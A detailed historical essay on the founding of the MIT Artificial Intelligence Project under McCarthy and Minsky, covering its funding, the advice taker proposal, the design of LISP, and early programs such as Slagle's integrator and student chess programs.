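# The MIT Artificial Intelligence Project of McCarthy and Minsky, 1958 to 1962

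## How McCarthy and Minsky started the project, and when

The MIT Artificial Intelligence Project was a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose members wrote programs for problems that people ordinarily need intelligence to solve. The mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started it in 1958 and ran it together until McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1962. The project was part of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics (RLE), which was funded largely by a joint contract from the US armed services. The group produced the programming language LISP, and over the following decade it grew into the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

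Most of what people say about the founding comes from McCarthy and Minsky, who told the story for some forty years and did not always tell it the same way. Dated memos and a printed report from the group's first months settle some of the disagreements.

### The founders and the Dartmouth summer

McCarthy traced his interest in thinking machines to September 1948, when he heard psychologists at a symposium compare the brain with the computer. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he added that when he looked up the proceedings many years later, he expected a discussion of intelligent machines but found no hint of one. Other recollections in this history may also be mistaken.

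McCarthy went to Princeton in 1949 for a doctorate in mathematics, and Minsky entered the same department a year later. Both were interested in modeling the brain, but they approached it differently. Minsky built an electronic machine modeled on a network of nerve cells and wrote his 1954 thesis about learning in such networks. McCarthy tried to describe a brain and its surroundings as a finite automaton, a device that moves between a fixed set of internal states, but dropped the idea because he saw no way for the states to represent what the brain knew. Both spent the summer of 1952 at Bell Laboratories in the group of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

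In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that he hardly thought about using computers until 1955, when a summer job at IBM changed his mind. He had already taught at Princeton and Stanford, and had just moved to Dartmouth College, where he worked from February 1955 to June 1958 according to his curriculum vitae, *Biography of John McCarthy* (1989). His manager at IBM was Nathaniel Rochester, one of the designers of the company's early computers. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Rochester then organized the 1956 Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence, which people often cite as the beginning of the field.

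McCarthy had hoped that several people working full time for a summer would make significant progress. By his own account, they did no real joint work. Some of those he invited never came, and nearly all the others came for short stays that only partly overlapped. People who already had a line of research mostly continued it. McCarthy and Minsky had theories, but only Arthur Samuel, who had a checkers program, and the team of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, who had a program that proved theorems in logic, could report results from a running computer.

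At the workshop, McCarthy picked up the idea of storing data as lists from Newell, Simon and Shaw. A list is a chain of memory cells, each holding an item and the address of the next cell, so a formula can grow or shrink while the program works on it. McCarthy disliked the language they had built around lists, and two years later he began LISP. During the summer of the workshop, Minsky proposed a geometry program that would use a diagram and try to prove only what was true in it. Rochester gave the job to Herbert Gelernter at IBM, with McCarthy as a consultant, so the only new program to come directly out of the workshop belonged to IBM rather than MIT.

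McCarthy had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" for the workshop after he and Shannon edited a volume of papers under the modest title *Automata Studies*. He was disappointed that most of the contributors had written about automata rather than machine intelligence.

He judged that the workshop had little direct scientific result, but the four men who organized it at Dartmouth were later the four professors in the new MIT group. McCarthy and Minsky first listed the group's members in *Artificial Intelligence*, in RLE's Quarterly Progress Report of January 15, 1959. The professors were McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon (who had moved to MIT in 1956) and Rochester (a visitor).

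McCarthy came to MIT in September 1957 on a Sloan Foundation fellowship. John Kemeny, the head of Dartmouth's mathematics department, had arranged it and expected him back, and McCarthy admitted fifty years later that he had double-crossed Kemeny by staying. A timeline in the MIT School of Science's *Natural fit* dates the fellowship to the fall of 1956, but this must be a mistake. McCarthy gave the 1957 date in both McCarthy (1972) and *Notes on the History of Time-Sharing at M.I.T*, and his curriculum vitae dates the fellowship from 1957 to 1959. Minsky was already nearby, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center. He became an assistant professor of mathematics at MIT in 1958, according to both the IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* and the Franklin Institute's *Marvin Minsky*.

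### A laboratory with free money and a computer in three shifts

RLE had opened in 1946 as the peacetime successor to MIT's wartime radar laboratory. The armed services funded it jointly, and its administrators stressed that the contract supported basic, unclassified research. By 1956 it had twenty-two research groups, some of them working on subjects far from electronics, such as Noam Chomsky's work on syntax. McCarthy and Minsky, two mathematicians who wanted to program intelligence, were therefore not especially unusual there.

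According to McCarthy's *History of Lisp* (1979), the armed-services contract gave Jerome Wiesner, the director since 1952, great freedom to start projects that he thought were of scientific interest, and McCarthy and Minsky never wrote a proposal. Funding for Dartmouth had been harder to get. The organizers had asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received half, by which time most of the people they wanted already had summer plans.

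The project used someone else's computer, the IBM 704 at MIT's Computation Center, which the physicist Philip Morse directed. According to the MIT electrical engineer Robert Fano in *The Birth of Time-Shared Computing*, Morse persuaded IBM in 1956 to install the machine at no charge, and MIT promised to put up a building in return. IBM divided the machine's day into three eight-hour shifts, one for MIT, one for other New England colleges and one for itself. McCarthy first encountered this arrangement as Dartmouth's representative. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), he said that IBM's people had scouted the colleges that would share the 704, and that he was the one they found for a summer job.

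*A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a history by MIT students, describes how programmers used the 704. A programmer punched the program and its data onto cards and handed the deck to an operator. The operators copied the day's decks onto a tape and ran it through the machine during the right shift. The programmer came back later for the results. This method, called batch processing, used an expensive machine efficiently, but a mistake in one card could ruin a whole run. Jerome Saltzer, an MIT computer scientist, told the students that work on artificial intelligence needed a dozen exchanges with the machine an hour, while batch processing gave one a day.

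Roughly a year before Wiesner gave them a room, McCarthy and Minsky were already working together at MIT on the practical obstacle to the research they had in mind. McCarthy's notes of 1972 describe a scheme that the two worked out soon after he arrived, for attaching a typewriter to the 704 so that a person could interrupt a running program. The Computation Center's staff gave the job low priority, and a better device from IBM then superseded it.

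### The conversation with Wiesner

In McCarthy's 1979 account, Wiesner asked him and Minsky what they needed. They asked for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch (a machine for punching cards). Wiesner in turn asked them to supervise some of the six mathematics graduate students RLE had committed to supporting.

By 2007 McCarthy had added details to the story. He said that he and Minsky had just decided they would like an AI project when Wiesner came down the hall. They told him and gave him the same list, and he replied, "And how about six graduate students?" McCarthy explained that Wiesner had committed himself to supporting six of them on the armed-services contract and had no idea what to do with them. A meeting in the hallway is plausible, since RLE was one floor above the Computation Center in the same building.

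The list of requests stayed the same for twenty-eight years, which is some reason to trust it, although people tend to repeat a story once they have written it down. The number of students changed from some of the six to all six. The January 1959 roster is consistent with either version, because it has nine names besides the four professors, including one from Brown University, and doesn't show who was a programmer and who was a mathematics student. The earlier version, with only some of the six, is probably safer.

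Minsky also remembered a chance meeting, but he remembered wanting students, whom McCarthy described as an unexpected extra. In Web of Stories' *Setting up the AI lab with John McCarthy*, recorded in January 2011, Minsky said that he and McCarthy had been talking about needing more students when they ran into Wiesner. Wiesner sent them to another person, who gave them access to the computer, and someone else gave them a room. The details deserve little weight, because Minsky also thought that Wiesner had perhaps just become president of MIT, which happened more than a decade later.

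On one detail, though, the documents support Minsky's account, and that is who helped the project start. McCarthy's versions give Wiesner all the credit, but in the first progress report he and Minsky stated that RLE and the Computation Center supported the work jointly. In his 1983 *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky thanked both Wiesner and Morse for finding the group its first space and funds. McCarthy may not have needed to ask Wiesner for machine time, because his fellowship had already placed him at the Computation Center, as he recalled in *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983).

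The only account that gives a sum of money is second-hand. Joel Moses, who wrote his MIT thesis in 1967, told Chiou and colleagues that the founders had asked for $50,000 and that the director had said OK. Neither founder mentioned an amount in his own accounts, and without a written proposal there is no obvious way to check the figure.

McCarthy gave two explanations for why Wiesner agreed so easily. In 1987 he said that Dartmouth had made the subject respectable by giving the field a name, so Wiesner met him and Minsky with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare". In 2007 he said, in effect, that Wiesner had six students to place. Both may be true, but the second explanation depends less on Dartmouth. Wiesner could spend money without a proposal and had already promised to support the students, so he was risking only a room and three salaries.

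McCarthy and Minsky ran the project together, with neither in charge. Minsky told the Academy of Achievement that whichever of them was there that day would say yes or no to anyone who came in with a question. They did not always make the same decision, but each could guess how the other would think. Minsky liked this arrangement enough to repeat it later with another partner, so his account may be slightly flattering. Still, both men signed the progress report, and McCarthy's curriculum vitae lists him as organizing and directing the project "with Marvin Minsky".

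### 1958 or 1959

McCarthy gave two dates for the start, but they may be compatible. In 1987 he dated the approach to Wiesner to the spring of 1958. In 1979 he wrote that he became an assistant professor in the fall of 1958 and that he and Minsky started the project then, but he didn't say when they had talked to Wiesner. The two statements would both be true if Wiesner agreed in the spring and the project started in the fall, after McCarthy's summer at IBM. However, the spring date rests on one sentence in an essay that McCarthy said he had written from memory. The conversation could also have taken place in September, if Wiesner really did agree on the spot.

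The project had its name, its two sponsors and a numbered series of memos before the end of 1958. The Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family* lists a twenty-page Memo No. 1 of the Artificial Intelligence Project, RLE and MIT Computation Center, dated September 1958, in which McCarthy set out the language that became LISP. Two more dated memos followed in October, and Rochester's Memo 5 is dated November 20. In the progress report of January 1959, McCarthy and Minsky cited the "Internal Memoranda" of the Artificial Intelligence Project, from September to November 1958, which confirms that the project's name was not a later addition to the catalog.

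Later writers nevertheless often date the project to 1959. Chiou and colleagues did so, although the interview with Moses that they quoted in support gives "about 1958". The MIT School of Science says the project began in 1959. The Franklin Institute says Minsky founded the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that year, and NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* says he cofounded "the AI laboratory". None of these sources identifies a founding event in 1959. The most likely candidate is the progress report, the first printed account of the group, but in it McCarthy and Minsky described work already under way. For instance, they reported that the part of a chess program that finds the legal moves was complete and working.

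In 1958 McCarthy and Minsky had a project inside RLE. Calling it a "laboratory" in these years is an anachronism that the founders helped to spread. Minsky wrote in 1983 that "we started the MIT-AI laboratory" soon after he and McCarthy became assistant professors. In the same essay he called his memory treacherous and dated McCarthy's departure to around 1964, two years after McCarthy actually left. The group joined Project MAC, a larger MIT computing program, in 1963 and decided to leave it in 1970.

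In a letter to the faculty and staff on January 25, 1971, Wiesner, by then MIT's provost, announced the formal establishment of an Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He wrote that the research group itself had been active since 1958 (Wiesner, 1971).

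## The first research aims: a program that takes advice, and the language LISP

McCarthy and Minsky explained in their January 1959 progress report why a group that wanted intelligent machines would spend most of its effort on communicating with the computer.

McCarthy and Minsky planned to program the computer to work directly with the abstractions in a problem, rather than to simulate "hypothetical physiological structures" such as networks of nerve cells. When nobody knows a method for solving a problem, a program has to search among possible solutions, and an interesting problem usually has far too many to try one by one. The program therefore needs heuristics, rules that guide the search towards likely solutions without guaranteeing one. McCarthy and Minsky wanted heuristics that would replace one enormous search with a hierarchy of searches over simpler spaces.

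If a solution takes six steps with thirty choices at each, there are 729 million sequences to try. If a heuristic suggests a good halfway point, the program can search for the two halves separately, which takes at most 54,000 tries. But if the halfway point is bad, the program may find nothing.

Testing a heuristic meant writing and running a program, which took too long in 1959. The group therefore put most of its effort into two tools. One was the advice taker, a proposed program that people could instruct by stating facts as well as by giving commands. The other was a programming language for symbolic expressions, intended for writing the advice taker.

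The group reprinted this statement almost word for word in January 1960, 1961 and 1963, but its members did not follow it strictly and seem to have used it more to set priorities than to rule out topics. In the 1963 report Minsky repeated the preference for abstractions over physiology and then listed neural nets among the group's areas of work. He and Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratory had finished analyzing learning in nets without loops and planned to study nets with loops.

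### Telling a program instead of reprogramming it

McCarthy presented the advice taker in November 1958 at a symposium in Teddington, England. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) describes the proposed program, which would reason from sentences in formal logic and act on some of its conclusions. McCarthy wrote that he and Minsky were to design it together, but that Minsky was not responsible for the views in the paper.

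McCarthy's ultimate aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, but Samuel had anticipated that kind of change. McCarthy knew of no program, existing or proposed, that could discover an abstract principle of the game. In theory, a machine could try out arbitrary behaviors, represented as nerve nets or computer programs. But interesting behaviors are extremely rare, and a small, interesting change in behavior rarely corresponds to a small change in the net or program.

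He concluded that a system that was to develop human-level intelligence needed at least five features:

1. It can represent every behavior, for instance in a general-purpose programming language.
2. Interesting changes in behavior have simple expressions.
3. All but the most routine behavior can improve, and so can the mechanism that does the improving.
4. It has or develops ideas of partial success, because on hard problems clear successes and failures are too rare to learn from.
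5. It can create subroutines and use them as units, and it can recognize a promising one that is useful only under certain conditions.

McCarthy worked mainly on the second. He reasoned that a program can only learn what it can be told, so he would start with telling and leave learning for later.

Programmers instruct a computer mostly in imperative sentences, commands to carry out in order. People instruct each other mostly in declarative sentences, which describe the situation, and add a few imperatives to say what they want. McCarthy granted that commands run faster and do not depend on what the machine already knows. But declarative sentences have logical consequences, and a program can combine them with its previous knowledge. Their order matters less, so the speaker can add an afterthought, and the speaker needs to know less about the current state of the system.

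McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences from what people tell it and what it already knows. He didn't say how wide is sufficient. He also wanted to state heuristics as sentences. In the logic program of Newell, Simon and Shaw and in Gelernter's geometry program, the programmers had built the heuristics into the code, so nobody could change them by telling the program something.

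### From the desk to the airport

McCarthy's example was a person who is sitting at a desk at home, has a car there, and wants to get to the airport. He wrote the particular facts and the goal like this:

```
at(I, desk)        at(desk, home)       at(car, home)
at(home, county)   at(airport, county)
walkable(home)     drivable(county)
want(at(I, airport))
```

The relation `at` is transitive: the desk is at home and home is in the county, so the desk is in the county. The other premises are general rules, which in English come to roughly this:

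- **Walking:** if two places are in the same walkable area and the person is at the first, the person can walk to the second.
- **Driving:** if two places are in the same drivable area, the car is at the first and the person is at the car, the person can drive to the second.
- **Going:** after going from one place to another, the person is at the second.
- **Planning:** if a condition makes an action possible and the action has a certain result, the action leads from the condition to the result. Actions that lead on from one another form a plan.
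- **Acting:** if a condition holds and a plan leads from it to something the person wants, do the first step of the plan.

The desk and the car are both at home, which is walkable, so the program deduces that the person can walk from the desk to the car. Home and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable, and the car is at home, so a person at the car can drive from home to the airport. By the going rule, the walk would put the person at the car and the drive would put the person at the airport. The planning rules join these steps into one plan that leads from `at(I, desk)` to `at(I, airport)`. Since the first condition holds and the person wants the second, the acting rule gives `do(go(desk, car, walking))`. The program then carries out this instruction, which starts the walk.

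McCarthy had only a tentative answer to the harder question of how the program would find these premises among everything else in its memory. The program would file facts under the expressions they were about. It would look first under the exact goal, `want(at(I, airport))`. Next it would look under the general goal of getting somewhere, where it would find the rules for walking and driving and an instruction to check where the person was. Finally it would look under wanting anything, where it would find the planning and acting rules. He hoped to formalize the heuristics in another paper before anyone started programming.

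### Objections at Teddington

The discussion that followed McCarthy's paper appears in the 1959 proceedings but not in the 1963 Stanford reprint. In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that McCarthy's proposal belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas".

Some of Bar-Hillel's objections were easy to answer. He thought `at` meant something like "near", so that by transitivity everything would be near everything else. McCarthy replied that he meant the relation between a place and a smaller place within it. Bar-Hillel also denied that walking to the car followed from the premises in any serious sense, since the person might call a taxi or cancel the flight. McCarthy answered that he had meant the example to help in thinking about kinds of reasoning, and agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model. But he thought the small example contained all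 the conceptual difficulties and that complexity would be easy to add once they were solved, while Bar-Hillel thought the gap was enormous.

Bar-Hillel's more serious objection was about relevance. He did not believe a program could take any problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones. McCarthy replied by explaining why he hadn't simply given the program the fact that one can drive from home to the airport. There would have to be such a sentence for every pair of places in the county (4,950 pairs for 100 places), and nobody remembers them all. This is a good argument for general rules, but it doesn't explain how a program with millions of facts would find the right rule. His only answer to that was the filing scheme in the paper, which no program had yet used.

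Selfridge thought Bar-Hillel should judge the program by whether McCarthy could get it to work, not by whether it was logically consistent. Bar-Hillel pointed out that McCarthy did want faultless deduction. Selfridge replied that he was defending McCarthy, not the program. McCarthy then sided with Bar-Hillel, saying that he intended the logic to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises.

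Bar-Hillel also complained that the example left out time, meaning details like the departure time and the car's speed. A more basic problem appears after the first action, because the premises have no times attached and none of them withdraws a fact. When the person has walked to the car, the going rule adds `at(I, car)`, but `at(I, desk)` is still there, so the acting rule again produces the order to walk to the car. After the drive, the going rule adds `at(I, airport)`, but no rule updates the car's location, so the program still has `at(car, home)` and cannot deduce that the person can drive back.

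McCarthy allowed for actions that move sentences from one list to another, so the program could perhaps have discarded old facts, but he gave no rule for when to do so. The premises are therefore enough for the program to choose a first step, but not to keep track of what happens next. Nearly five years later, *Situations, actions, and causal laws* (McCarthy, 1963) gave a formal theory of situations and the effects of actions, which McCarthy still intended for the advice taker.

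### What became of the advice taker

The advice taker appeared in the project's objectives every January, but progress was slow. In January 1960 McCarthy and Minsky reported that Minsky and Steve Russell, one of the project's two programmers, had begun to program a version, starting with routines to break a goal into subgoals.

A year later the plan was much narrower. In the January 1961 report by McCarthy and Minsky, Minsky described a version that dealt only with writing programs to handle algebraic quantities in a model computer. He was using it to study what a program should do when it has several goals and the plans for them work separately but not together.

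In January 1963 Minsky wrote that work related to the advice taker was "finally becoming concretely realized". He and T. Jones were running preliminary versions, but he gave no results. A year later he still wrote that the group "will" use LISP to program the advice taker, but this is weak evidence about the state of the work because he was repeating a sentence from the earlier reports. None of these reports describes a program that a person could improve just by telling it new facts, which was the point of the original proposal.

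In a 2007 interview with the Computer History Museum, McCarthy said that the 1958 paper contained the earliest of his ideas about intelligent machines that he still believed were on the right track. He thought that logic could handle common sense if it were extended, above all to allow conclusions that a person would withdraw on learning more. This would help with Bar-Hillel's taxi example, since the program could choose the car until it had a reason not to. But McCarthy also said that the problem of representing common-sense knowledge was "still unsolved, or at least incompletely solved".

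### How LISP works

The advice taker needed a language for taking sentences apart and putting new ones together. In the progress report of April 1959, McCarthy and Minsky gave this as the main requirement for LISP (short for "LISt Processor"), and McCarthy described the language in full.

LISP represents a formula as a list with the operation first, so x + 3y + z becomes `(PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z)`. A program can identify the sum from the first item and find the terms to add without analyzing the whole formula. On the IBM 704, each cell of a list was one word of memory, which had room for the addresses of both the item and the next cell.

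Three basic operations work on these lists. Given `(A B C)`, `car` returns the first item, `A`, and `cdr` returns the rest, `(B C)`. `cons` uses a free word of memory to join an item to the front of a list, so joining `A` to `(B C)` gives `(A B C)` again. The names `car` and `cdr` come from the parts of the 704's memory word.

In his 1979 history, McCarthy recalled that he invented conditional expressions after writing routines for legal chess moves in 1957 and 1958. He wrote the routines in Fortran, IBM's language for numerical work, and found its IF statement awkward, so he invented a function that chose between two values. But the computer worked out both values before choosing, and he wanted an expression that would make it work out only the one it needed. He later wrote such expressions in the form (p₁ → e₁, p₂ → e₂, ...). The computer tests the conditions p from left to right and returns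 the value of the expression e that goes with the first true one.

This makes it safe for a function to use itself in its own definition, which is known as recursion. The April 1959 report has the factorial as an example, with T standing for "true":

```
n! = (n = 0 → 1, T → n · (n − 1)!)
```

To compute 2!, the computer needs 1!, and for that it needs 0!. Then the first condition is true, so the computer returns 1 without computing the factorial of −1. McCarthy became convinced that he needed recursion in the summer of 1958, when he tried to write a differentiation program at IBM. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the natural program calls itself on each part, which Fortran did not allow.

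Programs like these leave behind lists that are no longer needed. In the earlier list language of Newell, Simon and Shaw, the programmer had to erase them explicitly, which McCarthy thought would spoil his neat definitions. LISP left them in place until the free memory ran out. The system then started from a fixed set of locations, followed every chain of addresses and marked each word it could reach by making its sign negative. It returned the unmarked words to the list of free ones and made the other signs positive again. This process, now known as garbage collection, took several seconds, so it was worthwhile only if it recovered thousands of words.

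According to Stoyan, in *Early LISP History (1956-1959)*, Daniel Edwards wrote the first garbage collector in June or July 1959, after the April description. Two members of the group remembered that R. Silver had first suggested the idea, but McCarthy persuaded Stoyan that he had thought of it himself.

### How a function on paper became an interpreter

McCarthy wanted to show mathematicians that LISP was a neater way to describe computation than the Turing machine, the idealized computer they normally used. One Turing machine can imitate all the others, so he wrote a LISP function, `eval`, that computes the value of any LISP expression. To do this, he had to represent LISP programs as LISP lists.

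`eval` takes an expression and a list that pairs each variable with what it stands for. If the expression is `(CAR X)` and X stands for the list `(A B)`, `eval` looks up X and then, because the operation is `CAR`, takes the first item of the list, which is `A`. For a conditional expression, it tests the conditions in order. For a function, it pairs the function's variables with the arguments and then evaluates the body.

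Russell saw that if he translated `eval` into machine code by hand, he would have an interpreter, a program that runs other programs without first translating them. In a 1974 talk that Stoyan quotes, McCarthy said he had told Russell that he was "confusing theory with practice" and that `eval` was for reading, not for computing. Russell wrote the interpreter anyway, and it made the language hard to change afterwards. McCarthy had expected people to write LISP in a notation closer to Fortran, but programmers got used to the lists and parentheses he had devised for the paper.

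In 2007 McCarthy said that he had written `eval` for the progress report of January 1959. This cannot be right, because the project's part of that report is a single page that does not include `eval`. The earliest surviving version is in Memo 8 of March 4, 1959, *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine* (McCarthy, 1959), which set out the theory of the language. Within three weeks McCarthy issued a correction, because `eval` could replace symbols inside an expression that it was supposed to leave unchanged. A revised version appeared in the progress report of April 15, by which time the interpreter was working.

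McCarthy may have been thinking of an earlier program. Stoyan quotes a Computation Center report of December 1958 in which McCarthy wrote that a routine for applying a function to its argument had been "programmed but not yet debugged", and that it would be the basis of an interpreter. Nobody knows exactly what the routine contained. Stoyan doubts that it was the `eval` of Memo 8, because a few test runs would have exposed the errors in that `eval`.

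Interpreted programs were slow, and the group had always planned to write a compiler, which translates a program into machine code before it runs. McCarthy wrote in 1979 that Robert Brayton's first attempt at one was unsuccessful. According to the January 1960 report, however, Brayton and David Park were finishing their compiler, and a compiled program had done in 0.6 minutes a calculation that the interpreter had not completed in 30. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin later replaced it with a compiler written entirely in LISP. According to a project memo listed by the Computer History Museum, theirs was the first compiler to compile itself.

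### Proof instead of debugging

By January 1960 McCarthy was also using recursive definitions to prove things about programs. His example in that month's report was this function:

```
f(n, m, p) = (m = n → p, T → f(n, m + 1, (m + 1) · p))
```

For n = 4, m = 2 and p = 1, the first condition is false, so the computer raises m to 3 and multiplies p by 3. It then raises m to 4 and multiplies p by 4:

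```
f(4, 2, 1) = f(4, 3, 3) = f(4, 4, 12) = 12
```

McCarthy wanted to prove that the answer is always (n!/m!) · p. In this case that is (24/2) · 1, which is indeed 12. His method, recursion induction, was to assume the formula for the f on the right-hand side of the definition and check that it then holds for the left-hand side. If m = n, the formula gives p, as it should. Otherwise the right-hand side becomes

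```
(n!/(m + 1)!) · (m + 1) · p = (n!/m!) · p
```

because the factor m + 1 cancels. The formula therefore holds whenever the computation ends. If m starts out larger than n, the computer keeps raising m and never stops, and the proof does not apply.

McCarthy called such proofs of simple properties "entirely mechanical", and he hoped that a computer could check them. Programmers could then prove that a program had the properties they wanted, instead of debugging it on one test case after another. He expected the theory to help with artificial intelligence too, because people who tried to make machines improve their own programs were, he wrote, putting most of their effort into "fighting the language". McCarthy recalled in 2007 that some of his students ignored his ideas about proving programs correct and wrote theses in pure logic, although at least two took up the subject later.

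## The students and the programs they wrote

The mathematics students whom Wiesner had offered the project ignored McCarthy's ideas about proving programs correct. In his 2007 interview with the Computer History Museum, McCarthy recalled that a couple of them worked on a LISP compiler, but he was not sure what the others did for the project. The lists of members in the January progress reports supply some of the missing information.

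| Report | Professors | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| January 1959 | McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon, Rochester (visiting) | Abrahams, Bobrow, Brayton, Hodes, Kleinrock, Leet, Luckham, Maling, Russell |
| January 1960 | McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon | Abrahams, Bobrow, Brayton, Edwards, Fox, Hodes, Luckham, Park, Russell, Slagle, Webber |
| January 1961 | McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon | Abrahams, Bobrow, Brayton, Edwards, Fox, Hodes, Luckham, Park, Russell, Slagle |
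| January 1963 | Minsky, Shannon | Abrahams, Bobrow, Edwards, Hart, Luckham, Roberts, Sutherland |

Rochester was applying LISP to routine problems in mathematics and engineering whose answers should be formulas instead of tables of numbers. The staff included Russell, who had turned `eval` into an interpreter, and Phyllis Fox, who had a doctorate and wrote the first LISP manual.

Most of the others were probably graduate students, although the lists do not mark them as such. McJones confirms in *Remembering Michael Levin (1940-2025)* that Brayton was working on a doctorate in mathematics. Brayton later said that his LISP compiler was fully working by 1961 and called McCarthy's verdict on it "unfair".

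Undergraduates were not on the lists, even when they had written part of the report. Levin, who wrote the later LISP compiler with Hart, was one of them. He took a graduate course from Minsky in his second year at MIT and had apparently joined the LISP work before graduating in 1962.

The 1963 list is short partly because it covers only RLE. In a note to the list, Minsky named nine more members of the group who worked at the Computation Center, including Selfridge, Slagle and six graduate students.

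McCarthy's remark that the mathematics students wrote theses in pure logic is not true of all of them. In the same interview he agreed that Paul Abrahams was one of the six, and Abrahams wrote his dissertation on a program that checks proofs. By January 1963 David Luckham was working on a theory of when two programs are equivalent, which is close to what McCarthy had wanted.

### Slagle's integration program

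*A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961) was James Slagle's doctoral thesis in mathematics, and Minsky supervised it. The program, SAINT ("Symbolic Automatic Integrator"), took a formula and looked for another whose derivative was that formula. Differentiation needs only a fixed rule for each operation, but a student who integrates has to choose among the standard transformations of calculus, and a bad choice can make the problem harder.

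One of Slagle's examples was this integral:

```
∫ sec²t / (sec²t − 3 tan t + 1) dt
```

A student could solve it by substituting u for tan t. The derivative of tan t is sec²t, and sec²t is equal to 1 + tan²t, so the integral becomes

```
∫ du / (u² − 3u + 2) = ∫ du / (u − 2) − ∫ du / (u − 1)
```

Both integrals on the right are standard forms, so the answer is ln|tan t − 2| − ln|tan t − 1|, plus a constant.

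As these steps show, a transformation in SAINT could replace the integral with another one, split it into several, or solve it outright. Since more than one transformation might apply at each point, the program built up a tree of subproblems. It chose transformations by recognizing patterns in the formula, and it chose which subproblem to work on next by estimating how difficult each one was and how much progress it had made so far.

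The program had solved only some simple problems by January 1960. A year later, in the report by McCarthy and Minsky, Slagle wrote that it was complete and had integrated about 70 forms, 38 of them from MIT's final examinations in freshman calculus. The integral above and his other example each took about 13 minutes on an IBM 7090, a faster successor to the 704.

In his journal article of the same title, Slagle reported as his final result that the program solved 52 of the 54 examination problems he tried, in an average of two minutes each. The two 13-minute examples were therefore unusually slow, unless he had sped the program up in the meantime. He concluded that a computer could integrate far faster and more cheaply than a person. This is doubtful for those two examples, which a good student could probably have finished in less than 13 minutes.

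The main obstacle was memory. The 7090 had 32,768 words, and Slagle spent a good part of a year squeezing SAINT into them. There was still no room for the LISP compiler, so he ran the program with the much slower interpreter. He also had no room for several heuristics that might have saved time. He warned that researchers working on anything more complex than integration would need much larger memories, or they would spend too much of their effort on coding difficulties.

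SAINT was the project's best evidence for its heuristic approach. But calculus was well suited to that approach, because Slagle could list the useful transformations in advance and the program could check whether it had found a solution.

### Chess

In January 1959 McCarthy and Minsky reported that Abrahams, Kleinrock, McCarthy and Shannon were writing a chess program. That fall a group of second-year undergraduates, who called themselves a "sophomore syndicate", took over the work. By January 1961 the group's members were Alan Kotok, M. P. Lieberman, C. W. Niessen and B. F. Wells.

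The students already had routines for making legal moves, and in their first year they wrote a program to find checkmates in three moves, which involve three moves by the attacker and two replies. Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play*, put the number of choices in a chess position at about 30, which makes roughly 24 million sequences of five moves. The students therefore needed a way to pick out the promising ones.

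They concentrated on the enemy king's square and the eight squares around it. In a mate the king is under attack and cannot escape to any of the eight. (Strictly, the defender must also be unable to capture the attacking piece or block its path.) The students then studied 150 three-move mates from actual games and found that the first move was a check in all but six. From this and further statistics they drew up an order of priority for the attacker's moves:

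1. Checks.
2. Moves that leave the enemy king fewer squares to go to.
3. Moves that would do so if one friendly piece were not in the way.
4. Moves that eliminate a piece defending the squares around the king.

The program looked at all the checks first, then scored the other moves. If the opponent had many possible replies, it ranked them by the same rules in reverse and followed up the best one. For the third move it examined only checks, since every mate is a check. The students' description is too brief to show whether the program also followed up other replies. If it didn't, it could have accepted a mate that a different reply would have prevented.

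The program was working by May 1960. It took an average of 1.1 minutes to solve a problem on the IBM 704, and never more than 3.6 minutes when there was a solution. The students gave no figure for how often it missed a solution. They wrote most of it in Fortran instead of the project's own LISP.

Looking at checks first works partly because a player in check has few legal replies. Newell and Simon described another mating program that first tried the moves leaving the opponent the fewest replies. In one position, the program found a mate eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches.

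In 2007 McCarthy credited Abrahams with the program for three-move mates, but he was almost certainly mistaken. The four undergraduates described the program as their own work in January 1961. A year earlier, McCarthy and Minsky had reported that the sophomores had taken over the chess work and that Abrahams was programming part of a system for checking proofs. McCarthy may have been thinking of the earlier chess routines, which Abrahams helped write.

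McCarthy also said that Abrahams's program used his proposal for what is now called alpha-beta search. For example, a player who sees that the opponent could answer a move by capturing the queen can reject that move without looking at the opponent's other replies. The students did not mention this method in their account of the mating program, but they later used it in their program for whole games. McCarthy acknowledged that Samuel's checkers program and the chess program of Newell, Simon and Shaw also had some form of it.

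### The plan for "masterly chess"

In the fall of 1960 the students started on a program that would play complete games. They read about earlier programs, including Shannon's, and decided that all of them suffered from "aimlessness". A human player follows a strategy, so they studied how people form one and planned a program that would do the same.

After each move by the opponent, the program would update its strategy based on material (the pieces each side had left), mobility and time. The strategy would determine the order of a set of move generators, each of which proposed one type of move. The program would try the proposed moves on an imaginary board, generate the opponent's replies in the same way, and continue until it reached stable positions, which it would score. It would then work backwards through the tree, assuming that each side chose its best move, and play the move with the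 highest score.

The students wrote that a proper version of this would be "capable of playing masterly chess". They thought it would include every classical part of the game except possibly the psychology. They admitted they had not given all their reasons, and they did not yet have results from a complete game.

Kotok described the finished program in his bachelor's thesis in electrical engineering, *A chess playing program for the IBM 7090 computer* (Kotok, 1962), which McCarthy supervised. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, the program could beat amateurs by the time the students graduated in 1962. In a project memo, Kotok more modestly compared it to an amateur who had played about 100 games, based on parts of only four games. The program took five to twenty minutes per move.

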